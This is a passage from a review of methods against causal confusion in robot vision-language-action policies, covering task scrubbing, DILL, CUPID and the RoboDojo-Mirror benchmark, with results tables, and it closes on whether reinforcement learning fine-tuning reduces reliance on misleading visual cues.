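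L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_action is the policy's error on the recorded actions, L_task is the classifier's error and w is a weight. The classifier learns to reduce L_task. Before the training signal reaches the visual part of the network, the program reverses its sign, so that part learns to increase L_task.

The table gives results for the largest viewpoint gap, as percentages before and after adding task scrubbing. SmolVLA-V1 uses an older backbone than SmolVLA, and π₀.₅ is the successor to π₀.

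| Policy | Followed the viewpoint in the swapped test | Success in the swapped test | Success with familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π₀ | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π₀.₅ | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Researchers should measure cue-following separately from success, because a policy can fail without following the misleading cue. SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint, yet it succeeded in only 10 per cent of swapped trials before scrubbing. With π₀.₅, task scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the policy still followed the viewpoint about 90 per cent of the time.

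The method also worked on other cues. In a second simulator, the background colour was correlated with the side where the robot had to place a cube. π₀'s success in the swapped test rose from 0 to 62 per cent. On a real robot, both the colour of a cup and the background were correlated with the side where the cup belonged. When the researchers swapped these cues, SmolVLA-V1 always followed them before scrubbing and never did afterwards, and its success rose from 0 to 100 per cent. This result comes from one training run in each condition.

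Task scrubbing does not remove the misleading information. The classifier did no better than chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the visual encoding of the task keeps shifting during training, which makes the instruction a more stable guide. As evidence, they found that changing the instruction came to affect the action representation more than changing the image did.

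That shift towards the instruction can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also tried penalising the action part of the network for attending to the image. With this penalty, the instruction accounted for over 90 per cent of this combined effect in every policy they tested, but π₀ still followed the viewpoint in 68 per cent of swapped trials.

The researchers chose w separately for each policy and task by checking which value worked best in the swapped test. An engineer who doesn't know the cue can't build that test, and there is not yet a method for choosing w from ordinary training data. The experiments also covered only two tasks. In a larger collection of tasks, the image often provides legitimate information about the task, for example when the instruction is vague, and scrubbing might make that information harder to use.

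### Predicting the future without the viewpoint

DILL, the method from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, also changes what the policy represents, but it starts with altered copies of robot videos. The alterations include new viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting and sensor noise. One encoder learns to represent the same clip similarly under different alterations, so it should keep what happens in the clip. A second encoder learns to represent different clips similarly when they have the same alteration, so it should keep the visual style. Another loss discourages the two encoders from storing the same information.

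The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's representation of the next stretch of video. For a robot reaching for a bowl, this target should reflect the arm's progress towards the bowl but not the camera angle. The policy chooses its actions from this prediction and a representation of the current scene. Training discourages the scene representation from containing visual style. Once deployed, the robot needs only its current images and the instruction.

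The researchers tested DILL on ten LIBERO tasks. In training, five tasks appeared only from the left and five only from the right, and the test swapped the sides.

| Version | Success with familiar pairings | Success with swapped views | Followed the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VLA | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Plain VLA with the altered videos | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Prediction of an ordinary video representation | 76% | 0% | 65% |
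| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

Adding varied videos hardly reduced the confusion, and neither did predicting a future representation that still contained the viewpoint. Separating task from style did reduce it. The version without future prediction resisted the cue as well as the full method did, so prediction doesn't seem necessary for this, though it may help the robot carry out familiar tasks. Results were similar in a real-robot test with swapped pairings of target colour and viewpoint. The plain VLA followed the command in 29.7 per cent of trials, DILL in 80.2 per cent, and a version that used the current task representation instead of the future one in 83.3 per cent.

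DILL's best-known result comes from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark by Senyu Fei and colleagues that makes controlled changes to LIBERO's object layouts, robot starting positions, instruction wording and scene appearance. On the four visual categories, DILL averaged 69.1 per cent success, 11.4 percentage points above OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest competitor. All the policies compared used a single external camera.

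| Policy | Original scenes | Camera moved | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% |
| Plain VLA with the altered videos | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% | 38.2% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% |

DILL's lead over OpenVLA-OFT comes entirely from tests with moved cameras and sensor noise. OpenVLA-OFT did better with new lighting, new backgrounds and the original scenes. DILL's encoders had also trained on the same general kinds of alterations, though not on LIBERO-Plus images. The plain VLA trained with these alterations did much worse, so exposure alone doesn't explain the result.

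LIBERO-Plus measures robustness to changes in the image, like the benchmarks with moving backgrounds. The swapped-view tests are better evidence that DILL reduces causal confusion, because they pair a view with a task in training and then reverse the pairing, which LIBERO-Plus does not do. However, the LIBERO-Plus average can be compared more widely.

### Tracing a failure back to the demonstrations

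DILL's designers had to decide in advance which visual changes should not matter. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the robot's successes and failures. Like resampling rare cases, it changes how much influence different recordings have, but it selects whole demonstrations by how they affect the robot's results.

In the bookshelf task described earlier, when the background was white, the trained policy often pulled a book out horizontally even if another book lay on top. Horizontal and vertical pulls were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared more often with one background colour.

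Cupid estimates how the policy's return would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. For a demonstration ξ, it calculates

score(ξ) = average over trials τ of [R(τ)/H · Σ influence of each step in ξ on each action in τ]

R is +1 for a successful trial and −1 for a failure, and H is the number of steps. The influence term estimates how much the probability of the action the robot took in the trial would rise if a recorded step were given more weight. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed trials more likely. The low-scoring demonstrations here were mainly horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Removing them left the more balanced mix that raised success to 84 per cent, or 21 of 25 trials.

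Cupid traced the failures without anyone identifying the background as misleading, but the trials had to include stacked books for those failures to occur. Agia and colleagues used 25 trials for each real-robot task and found that harder tasks may need more.

Methods that rated demonstrations by general quality barely helped. They favoured the horizontal pulls because these varied less across demonstrations, although every demonstration had succeeded.

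The bookshelf policy was a smaller network trained for this one task, not a VLA. But in two other tasks, tying a rope and tucking a bin under a shelf-like receptacle, fine-tuning π₀ on data that Cupid had selected using such small policies also improved its performance. Agia and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining does not by itself teach a VLA to ignore bad examples in its fine-tuning data. In both tasks, however, the problem was poor or fragile technique rather than a misleading background, so these results don't show whether Cupid can remove a background cue from a VLA.

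### When a robot reaches for a reflection

Large robot policies can also fail visually for reasons other than causal confusion. For the RoboDojo-Mirror benchmark, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, 2026) added mirrors to simulated scenes. They tested five policies on eight tasks with one mirror, two mirrors or a reflective tabletop. Without mirrors, the policies succeeded in 61 to 73 per cent of trials. Averaged over the three mirror conditions, success rates fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that controlled the robot by calling motion tools, had the smallest drop.

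A mirror is also an obstacle, so the researchers repeated the tests for two policies with non-reflective panels of the same shape. With two mirrors, one policy failed only with the mirrors in 25 trials and only with the panels in two. For the other policy, the numbers were 42 and three. In at least half of the mirror-only failures, the robot didn't touch either surface.

On reflective tabletops, some robots seemed to reach for an object's reflection, while others misjudged the position of the real object. In three grasping tasks, a reflective tabletop reduced the success rate of a policy called VPP2 from 97.8 to 4.4 per cent. In almost every trial, the gripper closed and lifted without the object inside. On real robots, π₀.₅'s success rate fell from 77.5 per cent without a mirror to 27.5 per cent on a mirrored tabletop.

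In these trials the policy may be responding to the right feature, the target object's appearance, but in a place where there is nothing to grasp. RoboDojo-Mirror adds an unfamiliar copy of this causal feature, rather than tying a nuisance feature to an action in training, so a policy could pass the swapped-view tests and still fail in front of a mirror. To fix this, the policy would need to judge more accurately where objects are, rather than rely less on a nuisance feature.

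### Does fine-tuning by reinforcement learning help?

There is little direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes VLAs rely more or less on misleading cues. The available studies mostly test new scenes, objects or starting positions. They don't pair a cue with a task during reinforcement learning and then reverse the pairing.

Studies of reinforcement learning for vision-language-action models (VLAs) report mixed results on visual changes. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* finds that reinforcement learning does much better than supervised fine-tuning at carrying out movements under new conditions, moderately better at handling new objects and instructions, and about equally well under visual changes. *π_RL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made VLAs more robust to visual changes, but that the gains did not transfer well to entirely new tasks. Greater robustness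 could come from more practice at recovering from mistakes, so neither result shows whether the policies relied less on a misleading cue.

The effect is predictable in simple cases. If the simulator shows every task from every viewpoint and rewards only the instructed task, a policy that follows the viewpoint will often fail and earn less reward. But if each task keeps its usual viewpoint, following the viewpoint earns full reward, just as running to the end of the level did when the coin was always there. Training would then not correct a policy that already follows the cue.

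Reinforcement learning can also narrow what a policy experiences. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) finds that it makes a VLA's attempts more alike overall, although the successful ones become more varied. With less variety overall, the policy could meet fewer cases that reveal a misleading cue, as in the small mazes where agents settled into fixed routes, but the study doesn't test for misleading cues.

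Evidence from video-language models, which are related to VLAs, suggests that a reward can encourage shortcuts. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) studies models rewarded for correct final answers to questions about videos. This training can teach a model to ignore the video and answer from patterns in language. The researchers measure this by changing the video so that the correct answer changes, then checking whether the model's answer stays the same. The confused VLAs make the opposite mistake, relying on the image and ignoring the words. These results may not carry over to VLAs, because a robot also has to act on what its cameras show.

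Some researchers now train explicitly for visual robustness. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) adds objectives to PPO when fine-tuning OpenVLA and π₀.₅. It compares the result with ordinary PPO on a task where the robot has to put an object on a plate among visual distractors. The test scenes include visual conditions that were not in training.
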